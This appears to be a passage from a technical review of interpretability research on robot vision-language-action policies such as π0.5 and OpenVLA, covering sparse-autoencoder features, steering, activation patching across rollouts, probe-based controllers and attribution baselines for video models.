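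Swann and colleagues steered the robot with each feature in three tasks by adding the feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. With F128, the robot moved to the right object but hovered above it without picking it up. With F1902, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

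In these examples, both effects match the features' names and last through the episode as the camera view changes, so they pass the rollout test. However, the paper doesn't report success rates for them or compare them with an equally large push along another feature. π0.5 tends to keep approaching objects or trying other parts of the task even under strong edits, so without that comparison, some of what the robot did with F1902 could be the usual behaviour of a disturbed policy.

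Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear activation pattern had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. F128 and F1902 are good evidence that π0.5 has some directions for manipulation stages that many tasks share, but these two features may not be typical, even among the general features.

### How far 30 labels go

When the regression had to predict each hand label from the other 29, it got all 30 right for LIBERO and 29 right for DROID. Even if the 30 features had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. At layer 5, that would be about 200 wrong labels, six times the number of features labelled general. The sample wasn't random, because Swann and colleagues left out ambiguous features. They describe features as lying on a spectrum between the two types.

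The labels aren't independent of the statistics either, because the hand-labelling rules required general features to activate in bursts and to appear in a large part of the dataset. The regression's accuracy shows that it reproduces those rules, but not that the rules detect memorization.

The published weights show what happens to a rare skill. Suppose a feature for turning a stove knob comes on once per episode, in 5% of LIBERO episodes. Leaving out the small contributions of peak strength and run length, its total is

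$$-4.20 + 1.89 \times 1 + 1.80 \times 0.05 = -2.22$$

which gives a 10% probability of being general. Even if it came on once in every episode, the probability would be only 38%.

Swann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give two real examples. F1939 responds to the robot's starting pose in 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene, but the probability calculated from its statistics is 27%. F1381 responds to lids made of metal, glass, paper or plastic in DROID, and its probability is 18%. Swann and colleagues describe F1381 as a feature for grasping a lid. But it stays active for 99% of an episode, so it more likely indicates that the scene or task involves a lid.

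Recovering from a failed grasp is another skill that should be rare in demonstrations. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a three-direction feature in π0.5 for this skill, which marked failures in about 6.5% of DROID episodes. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 again without letting it learn from the moments the feature marked, 1.4% of the training data. To test recovery, they manually closed the robot's gripper too early. The new policy took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, while the ordinary policy took 3.1. When they left out a similar amount of data chosen in other ways, reopening took 3.5 to 5.7 seconds. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials, so this rare feature had located the data for a particular skill.

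In language models, rarity is a desirable property of a feature. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on very little text, but it isn't a memory of one document if it responds to the bridge in new sentences. The equivalent test for a robot would compare a feature's activity in training episodes with its activity in new attempts in the same scene. A feature that responds equally to both represents the scene, not a stored sequence of movements. Swann and colleagues computed their LIBERO statistics on the fine-tuning data alone, so their "memorized" group can contain both features that represent scenes and features that store movement sequences.

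Other evidence that these policies memorize is more direct than the 98% figure because it concerns behaviour. Swann and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, which makes systematic changes to the benchmark. Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the original can drop to nearly zero on this variant. Swann and colleagues also report that steering with memorized features sometimes seemed to make the robot repeat a learned sequence.

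### The dataset or the dictionary?

LIBERO and DROID differ by only a few percentage points at layer 5, and the two figures come from different regressions. A feature that switches on 1.5 times per active episode, appears in half of all episodes, and has a peak strength and relative run length of 0.1 has a 39% probability of being general under the LIBERO regression and 61% under the DROID regression. Part of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the regressions.

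Comparing versions of π0.5 on DROID avoids this problem. The median probability fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a training method that prevents the action expert from changing the backbone. These differences fit Swann and colleagues' explanation but are very small.

Another possible problem is that the 99.5% for OpenVLA comes from tasks the policy was not fine-tuned on. The paper lists a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but takes its activations from LIBERO-Goal, a different set of tasks. It also describes LIBERO-Goal as matching the fine-tuning data, so one of these details may be wrong.

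Averaging the tokens could also produce scene features. The background fills most patches and differs between scenes, while the gripper fills only a few. An SAE reduces its error fastest by encoding whatever varies most, so it may use much of a small dictionary for backgrounds. Training the same SAE on an untrained network would show how much of the 98% comes from LIBERO's few scenes rather than from what π0.5 learned. In one experiment, Swann and colleagues kept the word tokens separate and found fewer than ten general features per layer. But they averaged all the patches from each camera, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for images.

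Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the memorization result depends on how the SAEs are built. They trained their SAEs on every token separately, with dictionaries four times as wide as the activation. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", instead of naming features by eye. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active and the name also held on new episodes.

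The names for OpenVLA's features were tested on new starting positions and on a task that wasn't used to train the SAE or choose the names. The names remained valid for features of both the robot's state and its next movement. In a demanding control test, single neurons, random directions and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names.

However, a named feature needs to be active in only 5% of the cases where its concept applies, so a feature for closing the gripper may be inactive during most closures. Ahmed and colleagues show that some of OpenVLA's features carry over to a new task, but they don't report what share of all features is general, so most could be specific to a scene.

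*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* trained SAEs on about 52 million token activations, then edited two or three features at an object's name while a robot followed an instruction to put that object in a basket. In 45 of 60 trials, the robot instead put in a different object that the researchers had chosen. The objects and basket were in new positions each time, so replaying a stored movement would not have worked. Features made of three directions rather than one succeeded in 56 trials, which suggests that single directions split up some of the concepts the policy uses.

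### Policies that imagine the future

Mai and colleagues adapted the classification to compare VLAs with world-action models, policies that also predict how the scene will change. They added three statistics about the future to Swann and colleagues' four, and split general features into reactive ones, which describe what is happening now, and predictive ones, which give information about what comes next.

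| Policy | Activations | Memorized | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Current image | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| π0.5 | Action | 44.4% | 54.8% | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | Current image | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Predicted future | 80.0% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | Predicted future | 59.8% | 23.3% | 16.9% |
| FastWAM | Predicted future | 2.0% | 90.7% | 7.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Predicted future | 5.0% | 41.8% | 53.2% |

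Mai and colleagues' figures for π0.5 are far below the average of 97% that Swann and colleagues found across the backbone layers of their LIBERO version of the model. Mai and colleagues used a larger dictionary, different layers and labels, and activations from the policy's own rollouts. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither result can be treated as a fixed property of π0.5.

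LingBot-VA, which predicts the future before selecting an action, has by far the largest predictive share. But Mai and colleagues ran it on only 10 of the 40 LIBERO tasks, because the public version covers only those. With fewer tasks, a feature specific to one task appears in 10% of episodes instead of 2.5%, which makes it look more general. Those ten tasks are also longer, so a feature has more chances to switch on repeatedly.

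The VLAs' low shares of predictive features are partly a result of the method. None of the VLA features checked by hand were predictive. VLAs also have no imagined future to analyse, so Mai and colleagues compared features of the current image or action with the policy's later activations. They describe their evidence as associative, not causal.

### Choosing features by events

Swann and colleagues started with activation statistics, then watched videos to work out what the features meant. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts with the robot's movements. A program approximates the path of the robot's hand with straight lines, using as few points as it can while staying within a set error. These points, about four to seven per rollout, tend to fall where the movement changes.

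The program then groups similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. It keeps groups that occur in at least half of the task's episodes and treats them as events, such as approaching, grasping or releasing an object. A feature scores highly if its strength spikes briefly, steps up or steps down around an event. Because the events don't depend on the SAE, the method avoids the circularity in Swann and colleagues' labels. However, it can miss an object slipping from the gripper if the hand keeps moving as before.

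To test the scores, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero during LIBERO rollouts. They used OpenVLA's last layer because SAE reconstructions at the earlier layers they tested stopped the policy from working. Removing one of the five features that best matched events lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing very active features lowered it to about 64%, and removing random features made no clear difference. Matching features to events is therefore a better way to find features that affect OpenVLA's performance than selecting them by activity alone.

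When Jin and colleagues removed single features from the backbone of π0.5, the success rate fell by less than three percentage points. In the action expert, removing a top-ranked feature usually lowered it from 96% to almost zero, whether features were ranked by events or by activity alone. They interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features represent particular events.

They also removed features chosen for one task while the robot did other tasks from the same set. For both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, success dropped nearly as much on the other tasks as on the original one, which is hard to explain if each feature stores one task's movements. The features may still be general in a trivial way, for example if the policy needs them to produce any normal movement.

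Smaller edits showed more about what a feature does. Making one action-expert feature 1.5 times as strong caused the robot to lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and editing another feature in a different task caused it to lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. One of the two features came from the random comparison group, so a feature can be useful without a high event score.

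### A dictionary learned from text

If a VLA's backbone is a language model, an existing text SAE might work on it without training on robot data. Khan, Boskov and colleagues tried this in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a 2025 workshop paper. Their policy follows the design of Magma, a model for software and robot tasks, and is built on the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They inserted a public SAE trained on layer 25 of that language model at the same layer of the policy.

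The researchers collected pairs of similar scenes, one where the robot should open its gripper and one where it should close it, and averaged the differences in feature strengths. Adding this average while a simulated robot tried to put a carrot on a plate made the gripper open more often. Feature 4909 accounted for much of the difference, but steering with it also changed the strength of many other features.

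A dictionary learned from text can't contain memories of robot episodes, so a text feature that controls the gripper would be evidence that the policy reuses directions from its language model. Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the feature has this control, because they replaced the activation with the SAE's output without adding back the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. A text SAE may reconstruct robot activations badly, and the reconstruction error could itself affect the gripper. Running the SAE without editing the feature would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the edit.

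### When the name and the movement disagree

Retraining SAEs gave more consistent features in these robot studies than work on text SAEs might suggest. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs from different random starts and found similar top features in the episode they show. Ahmed and colleagues found that two SAEs for OpenVLA shared 81–83% of their named features. Neither result covers all the features the SAEs learned, and the features nobody could name may be the least stable.

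Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether a feature's name predicts the effect of steering with it, by holding named features at 1.5 times their highest normal strength throughout a rollout. In OpenVLA, the prediction held for 12 of 14 directions of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while steering with other features or along random directions barely changed it.

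In π0.5, strengthening SAE features moved the arm along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. When a feature that normally accompanies movement in the positive x direction was strengthened, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. Directions found by supervised probes had the same reversal, so the SAE isn't the cause.

The reversal may come from π0.5's flow matching, in which the program subtracts the action expert's output from a noisy movement. A feature that reflects a rightward movement already in the input may therefore make the model subtract more of that movement. The feature's name would correctly describe when it is active, but a researcher who steered with the feature would send the arm the wrong way.

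## Changing activations while a robot acts

A robot policy runs in a closed loop, so a test on one forward pass leaves out everything after the first movement.

### How small errors grow

Suppose an edit pushes the arm 1 millimetre off course at every step. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ steps, a simple model is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1\ \text{mm}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

where $a$ describes how the policy and the robot together respond to an existing error. With $a = 0.9$, the policy corrects a tenth of the error at each step. With $a = 1.05$, the error grows by a twentieth at each step, perhaps because the camera view has become unfamiliar. After 100 steps the error is

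$$e_{100} = \frac{a^{100} - 1}{a - 1}\ \text{mm}$$

which is about 10 millimetres for 0.9 and about 2.6 metres for 1.05. After one step it is 1 millimetre in both cases, so a test on a single forward pass can't tell them apart. Nor can it detect an edit that changes $a$ itself, for example by removing information that the policy needs to correct its course.

Theory gives a reason to expect trouble with robots in particular. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations makes larger errors at run time than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even if the system damps disturbances when left alone. When actions are discrete, as with words or chess moves, the errors grow at most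 polynomially.

The theorem is about errors from imperfect learning, but errors from an edit enter the control loop in the same way. The theorem also covers the worst case. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies accumulated less error, and that carrying out several predicted actions before taking a new observation reduced it further. π0.5 generates its movements in a similar way, so it may be less fragile than the theorem suggests.

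### Inserting an SAE into a running policy

In the November 2026 version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang measured how SAE reconstruction error affects whole rollouts. They replaced activations in five running VLAs with SAE reconstructions and counted how often the robot still completed its LIBERO task. They did not edit any features, so any drop in success comes from the SAE's errors.

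π0.5's action expert has 50 action tokens, one for each movement it plans. A per-token SAE reconstructs each of them separately. A mean-pooled SAE averages the 50 tokens, reconstructs the average and writes the result into all 50 positions.

The mean-pooled SAEs had an R² above 0.95, but they cut π0.5's success from 89.9% to 3.3%. With per-token SAEs, success was 81.3%. The high R² presumably measures how well the SAE reconstructs the average. If three tokens hold the values 1, 2 and 3, an SAE can reconstruct their average perfectly, but writing 2 into all three erases the differences between them. The 50 planned movements lose their differences in the same way.

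The table gives success rates averaged over layers. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, eight at a time.

| Model | No SAE | Per-token | Per-token with temporal loss | Mean-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
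| GR00T N1.5, action module | 83.9% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% |

Averaging does little harm in SmolVLA and GR00T, and in X-VLA it works better than the per-token method. Grant and colleagues suggest that the action tokens in these three models differ little from one another. The choice between the two methods also depends on which signal a researcher wants to keep, because a per-token SAE preserves the instruction signal in X-VLA's language pathway and a mean-pooled one does not.

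How much a per-token SAE lowers π0.5's success rate depends on the task and on the number of active features. Success fell by 2.8 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and by 15.7 on LIBERO-10. The tasks in LIBERO-10 are longer, so the larger drop is consistent with errors accumulating. In a separate test on two layers, success was about 45% with 32 active features per token. With 128, it was 85%, practically the same as without an SAE. Success with mean-pooled SAEs stayed below 5% on average, even with more features.

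### What to write back

The 3.3% figure also depends on how the program puts the reconstruction back. Let $x_i$ be the activation of token $i$, $m$ the average over tokens and $\hat{m}$ the SAE's reconstruction of that average. The method above is called replacement write-back:

$$x_i' = \hat{m}$$

The alternative is residual write-back, which adds the SAE's change to the original activations. Grant and colleagues say that this makes no difference for per-token SAEs, which fits the formula

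$$x_i' = x_i + (\hat{m} - m)$$

If the tokens hold 1, 2 and 3 and the SAE reconstructs their average as 2.1, replacement sets all three to 2.1. Residual write-back gives 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, which preserves the differences between tokens.

In single test cases, switching from replacement to residual write-back raised success with mean-pooled SAEs from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. The GR00T and X-VLA cases were unusually bad under replacement, which averages over 80% success on both models. Grant and colleagues didn't try residual write-back on π0.5. Their result shows that π0.5 needs the differences between its action tokens, but researchers may still be able to edit it through a mean-pooled SAE if they preserve those differences.

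### The failure on OpenVLA

The original OpenVLA did worst. SAEs with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96 reduced its success rate to 0% at every layer except the last. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues had found the same problem in their event-based study.

Grant and colleagues attribute the problem to OpenVLA's action tokens. A small error can change which bin the model picks for one of its seven quantities, and each choice influences the ones after it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded up to 99.2% of the time with an SAE in place.

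A shift to a neighbouring bin hardly changes the movement, so the damage must come from larger shifts or from a shift's effect on later tokens. Besides its different output format, OpenVLA-OFT predicts all its movements in one pass and plans eight steps ahead, and either difference could make it more robust. Researchers could isolate the effect of the bins by recording how far the SAE shifts each of OpenVLA's seven choices.

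The theory that discrete actions are safer depends on the policy usually picking exactly the right action. OpenVLA may no longer do that with an SAE in place, so this failure may not contradict the theory, although it seems to.

### Temporal training lowers success

Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs with a contrastive loss that rewards similar feature strengths at successive time steps. All five models succeeded less often with these SAEs than with ordinary per-token SAEs. For π0.5, the average similarity of feature strengths one time step apart rose from 0.857 to 0.997, where 1 means identical. Grant and colleagues conclude that the features no longer reflected how far the movement had progressed.

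Reconstruction error alone can't explain the result on GR00T, where the temporal SAEs reconstructed slightly better than the ordinary ones but success still fell from 80.0% to 76.2%. Reconstruction error probably explains much of the drop on OpenVLA-OFT, where the temporal SAEs had almost five times the error of the ordinary ones. The similarity between successive steps also reached only 0.717 on that model.

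Dokme and Vishwanath reported a benefit from a similar loss on video encoders, but they measured it by giving the features to a classifier that names the action in a clip, not by putting the reconstructions back into a running model. A "pushing" feature that stays constant throughout a push can help a classifier, but a policy controlling a robot arm also needs information about when to stop pushing. Their temporal training also made the reconstructions worse, so a policy running on them might well have failed.

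The training also differed. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the original text version of the loss to only 20% of the features and let the other 80% change freely from word to word. Grant and colleagues applied the loss to every feature, so none was free to follow the movement. They used the same loss weight as Bhalla and colleagues, 1.0, and tried no other. Dokme and Vishwanath used 0.1 or less in their balanced settings, although the weights aren't directly comparable because the temperatures differ too.

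Grant and colleagues advise against temporal training for VLAs. Their results support this when a strong loss is applied to every feature. It is still unknown whether a weaker loss on some features would also hurt a robot's performance.

### Copying activations for a whole rollout

In text, activation patching usually copies an activation at one position and measures the effect on the next word. To patch a robot policy, Grant and colleagues ran a source task, such as putting a bottle on a rack, and saved the outputs of chosen layers each time the policy planned its movements. They then gave the robot a different task, with its own scene and instruction, and replaced the same layers' outputs with the saved ones, step by step, throughout the rollout. In π0.5 they used layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert.

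The score also had to change, because a rollout has no single correct answer like "Bob". Grant and colleagues compared the robot's actions with those from normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta = \cos(\text{patched}, \text{source}) - \cos(\text{patched}, \text{destination})$$

The destination is the task the robot was supposed to do. An episode counts as an override if $\Delta$ is above 0.05, meaning the robot moved more like the source task. Episodes between −0.05 and 0.05 are ties, which the main override rate excludes. For example, if 48 of 100 episodes clearly follow the source, 2 clearly follow the destination and 50 are ties, the rate is 48/50, or 96%, although the patch clearly redirected fewer than half of all episodes.

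| Model | Override, ties left out | Override, ties counted | Success at destination task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Whether ties are counted hardly matters for π0.5 but matters a great deal for X-VLA. The comparison is inexact because the second column uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the action vector for X-VLA and GR00T. With the action vector and ties counted, X-VLA's rate is only 39.5%. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines the rates for two interventions, 78.6% for patches to the action expert and 25.6% for patches to the language pathway. On another benchmark, MetaWorld, SmolVLA's override rate was only 12.4%.

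Any strong disturbance can make the robot fail, so the low success rates in the last column aren't evidence that a patch redirected it. Grant and colleagues ran a more useful check by injecting random vectors of the same length into π0.5. The robot's movements then resembled the source more than the destination in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is close to chance. The effect on π0.5 therefore depends on the content of the copied activations.

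The order of the activations matters less. In a test of 54 episodes, shuffling the saved steps lowered π0.5's override rate from 100% to 87%, so much of the score must reflect the general direction of movement rather than a precisely timed sequence.

### The trials on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on seven tabletop tasks and used two of them, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they gave the toy instruction but patched in activations from the block task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they gave the block instruction and patched in activations from the toy task, the arm reached for the toy in all 26 trials but sometimes failed to grip it, and it completed the toy task in 18. Without a patch, the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do.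 With a random vector instead, it did so in 1 of 48 trials.

The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the patched arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block if one was there. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace, and that this explains why a small shift of an object can make a policy fail.

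The method makes this result hard to avoid, however. Overwriting the last layer fixes the output that π0.5 subtracts from its starting noise, so the total subtracted is the one from the source run, $\omega_s - a_s$. If the new run starts from noise $\omega_d$, the resulting movement is

$$a' = \omega_d - (\omega_s - a_s) = a_s + (\omega_d - \omega_s)$$

If the starting noise is the same, the last two terms cancel and the robot repeats the recorded movement exactly, as Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. They therefore reused the noise on the physical arm. In the simulated trials they used different noise, and in two examples the mismatch changed the action by 2.18 and 3.73, while the action itself had a length of 1.03.

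Even a robot whose policy tracked objects perfectly would grasp at empty air if someone moved the object and then replayed the policy's recorded output. Without the patch, π0.5 did reach for the moved object. The physical trials pass the rollout test for a narrower claim, that the last layers contain a finished movement that no longer depends on the scene. They don't show how π0.5 chose that movement.

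The better evidence that the movements are tied to absolute coordinates comes from behaviour without patching. When objects are moved in LIBERO-PRO, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. Changing the object's name in the instruction made no significant difference to where the hand ended up. The failures with moved objects could also occur because the vision system became less reliable during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues think this less likely because the task can still be identified from the activations using their probes. They haven't ruled out that the movements are tied to the layout of the scene instead of absolute coordinates.

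### Instructions that are readable but have little effect

Linear probes on the late layers of all five VLAs identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed its task in 96.7% of 30 trials when the instruction told it not to. Removing the instruction had very different effects depending on the model and the scene:

| Model and tasks | Success with instruction | Success without |
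|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 100% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, so the images don't show which task the robot should do. In LIBERO-Object, the scene gives stronger clues about the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction. A probe can read the instruction equally well in both cases, so its score doesn't measure how much the robot relies on the instruction.

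A more selective patch does show where π0.5 uses the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with the same number of filler tokens, so every other token kept its position. They then copied the average activations from runs with the true instruction into the language backbone, but only at the instruction's positions. The robot still used its own camera images and computed its own movements.

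With only filler words in its prompt, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. The patch raised this to 137, close to the 139 with the true instruction. Adding a single vector at layer 2 gave 113, while a random vector gave 6 and a vector from another task gave 2. The method directly extends patching in text models and passes both the intervention and rollout tests. It worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13, so π0.5 evidently reads the instruction in its early layers. The patches came from the same scenes, and the prompt contained no competing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that a patch can override a person's request.

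*STAGE* (2026) reports a failed attempt to change the original OpenVLA's actions by patching. The researchers copied in layer 16 activations from a run whose instruction named a different target. In only 37 of 100 examples, the patch moved the action towards the one the other instruction would produce. On average, the patched action was slightly further from that action than the unpatched one was (1.344 against 1.290), although a probe could read the target from the same layer. *STAGE* treats the test as preliminary. If OpenVLA also processes its instruction in early layers, layer 16 may have been too late for the patch to work.

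### Correcting an activation only when necessary

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the robot needs it. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead use a linear probe, which they call an observer, to decide how much to change. At each pass it estimates a property $\xi$ of the robot's behaviour from the average token activation $x$:

$$\hat{\xi} = w^\top x + b$$

If the estimate is above an allowed maximum, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

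$$u = (\xi_\text{max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

An equivalent formula handles a minimum. When the estimate is inside the allowed range, $u$ is zero. Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, the observer predicts that the robot will lift an object 0.15 metres, and the maximum is 0.10 metres. Then $u = (-0.006, -0.008)$, which lowers the estimate by 0.05 metres.

The program adds $u$ to every token, which shifts their average but keeps the differences between them. This may be why averaging works here, although it ruined π0.5 under replacement write-back. The controller also acts on the language backbone rather than the action expert.

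The formula's guarantee covers only the observer's estimate, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the robot's behaviour by running π0.5 in simulation and on a physical arm. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. "Value vectors" refers to Häon and colleagues' steering method.

| Preferred choice | No edit | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
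| Mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana instead of metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl instead of plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each physical result comes from 50 rollouts, and the robot picked up an object with every method. This is good evidence that a linear edit can control a choice over a whole rollout. But the observers learned from unedited rollouts of the same tasks, so they may not work in a new kitchen or with another mug. The baselines also don't include a random vector of the same size, and such a vector might favour one of two objects by accident.

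The controller also kept the height of a lift within limits far more often than changing the prompt did. Directly limiting the commanded movement worked well too, so editing activations was unnecessary for this. The controller is more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as which part of a mug to hold. It adds only about 1% to computing time.

In a workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that π0.5 was readable and OpenVLA poorly readable. In the revised version, they found linearly readable information about actions in all four models they tested. Scores for actions differed more between simulated and real data than between architectures. OpenVLA was also the only model tested on BridgeData V2, with one image and no measurements of the arm's position, so its scores don't isolate the effect of its design.

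### Patching single steps

When a robot gets different instructions in separate rollouts, the images differ once its movements do, so later differences in activation may come from the images rather than the words. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the inputs from one successful rollout and rerunning the policy on each of them with different instructions and the same starting noise. This isolates the effect of the instruction, but it can't show where the robot would have ended up under a different one.

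*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) also keeps the noise fixed. It patches only the information that the action expert receives from the vision-language model. It converts the predicted actions into a path through space and measures how far the patch shifts that path, relative to a reference path. This measure is similar to the recovery score used for text models, but it uses a path instead of a logit.

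Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used single steps to test which words affect the action expert. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-10 and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an absent object such as a trombone, or deleting the text. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they then restored the original instruction's activations one layer at a time and measured the change in flow-matching loss, which is the squared error between the model's output and the output that would lead to the demonstrated movement.

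GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly when the instruction was missing or its directions were reversed, but little when it was rephrased or named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The effects were concentrated in GR00T's early layers, while in π0.5 they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones.

This shows that the instruction influences the proposed movement, but not that the models understand it. The loss always compares the output with the original demonstration, so if someone replaces "left" with "right", a robot that correctly turns right gets a higher loss than one that ignores the change. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing with full rollouts or with demonstrations that match the altered instructions.

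Wulff and Cangelosi also compared these effects with the faster estimates from attribution patching. The correlation between the two was 0.946 on GR00T but only 0.089 on π0.5. For reversed directions, the estimates at several of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while actual patching had a clearly negative effect.

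## Attribution and circuits: what produced the output

Patching and steering show what happens when researchers change a computation. Attribution estimates how much each input or network component contributed to a single output, such as a generated clip or a robot's movement.

### Which pixels mattered

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compare an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents missing information. If $F$ is a single number computed from the output, pixel $i$ gets the score

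$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program scores each pixel by blending from the baseline to the input in perhaps 50 steps, averaging the gradient over those steps and multiplying the average by the pixel's total change. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so the map explains only that difference.

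An image researcher often uses a black picture as the baseline. A video researcher has more options, and they remove different things.

| Baseline | What it removes | What scores zero whatever the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Black clip | Appearance and motion | Black pixels |
| Blurred clip | Fine detail | Areas without detail, such as a plain wall |
| First frame repeated | Motion | The whole first frame and anything that never changes |

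Suppose a model computes the squared change in brightness between two one-pixel frames, $F = (p_2 - p_1)^2$. For a clip that goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the output is 0.36. With a black baseline, the first frame scores −0.12 and the second 0.48. With the first frame repeated as the baseline, the scores are 0 and 0.36. Both maps are correct, and the scores in each add up to 0.36, but a reader of the second map would conclude that the first frame didn't matter.

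Blurring has a different problem, which is that it preserves motion. A blurred ball still rolls across the picture, so a model that detects motion may give nearly the same output for the blurred baseline as for the original clip, and the scores then add up to almost zero. For a question about motion, the repeated frame is usually the best of the three baselines, as long as nobody treats the zeros in the first frame as a finding.

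### Testing the map

The usual test of an attribution map is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and check that the output changes more than when random pixels are deleted. In video, neighbouring frames often contain the same information, so deleting a patch from one frame may have little effect even if the model normally uses that patch.

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with VBVR-Wan2.2, a video diffusion model tuned on visual puzzles such as mazes. When they replaced one frame with noise at every denoising step, the model's puzzle score fell only slightly. They suggest that the model restored the frame from its neighbours. A fair deletion test for video would therefore remove an object from every frame in which it appears.

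Attention maps take less computation and need no baseline. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses attention rollout to show which parts of an image contribute to each image token. For each of the last $K$ layers of an image encoder, the method averages the attention matrices of the most focused heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and rescales each row to sum to 1. It then multiplies the $K$ matrices from the earliest layer to the last to get one matrix, $R$.

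In a video transformer whose tokens attend across frames, each row of $R$ would be a map over every patch at every time step. However, attention weights show where a token gets information, not whether that information affects the output. Challagundla and colleagues' attention rankings for I-JEPA hardly agreed with those from integrated gradients. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct counterexample. Some attention heads in its video generator clearly follow a ball along its path, but removing those heads leaves the path unchanged.

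Attribution maps of robot policies can also be checked against behaviour. $F$ might be the hand's sideways movement, with π0.5's starting noise held fixed. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of LIBERO-Object tasks without an instruction, so a map that attributed the output on those tasks mostly to the instruction would need an explanation.

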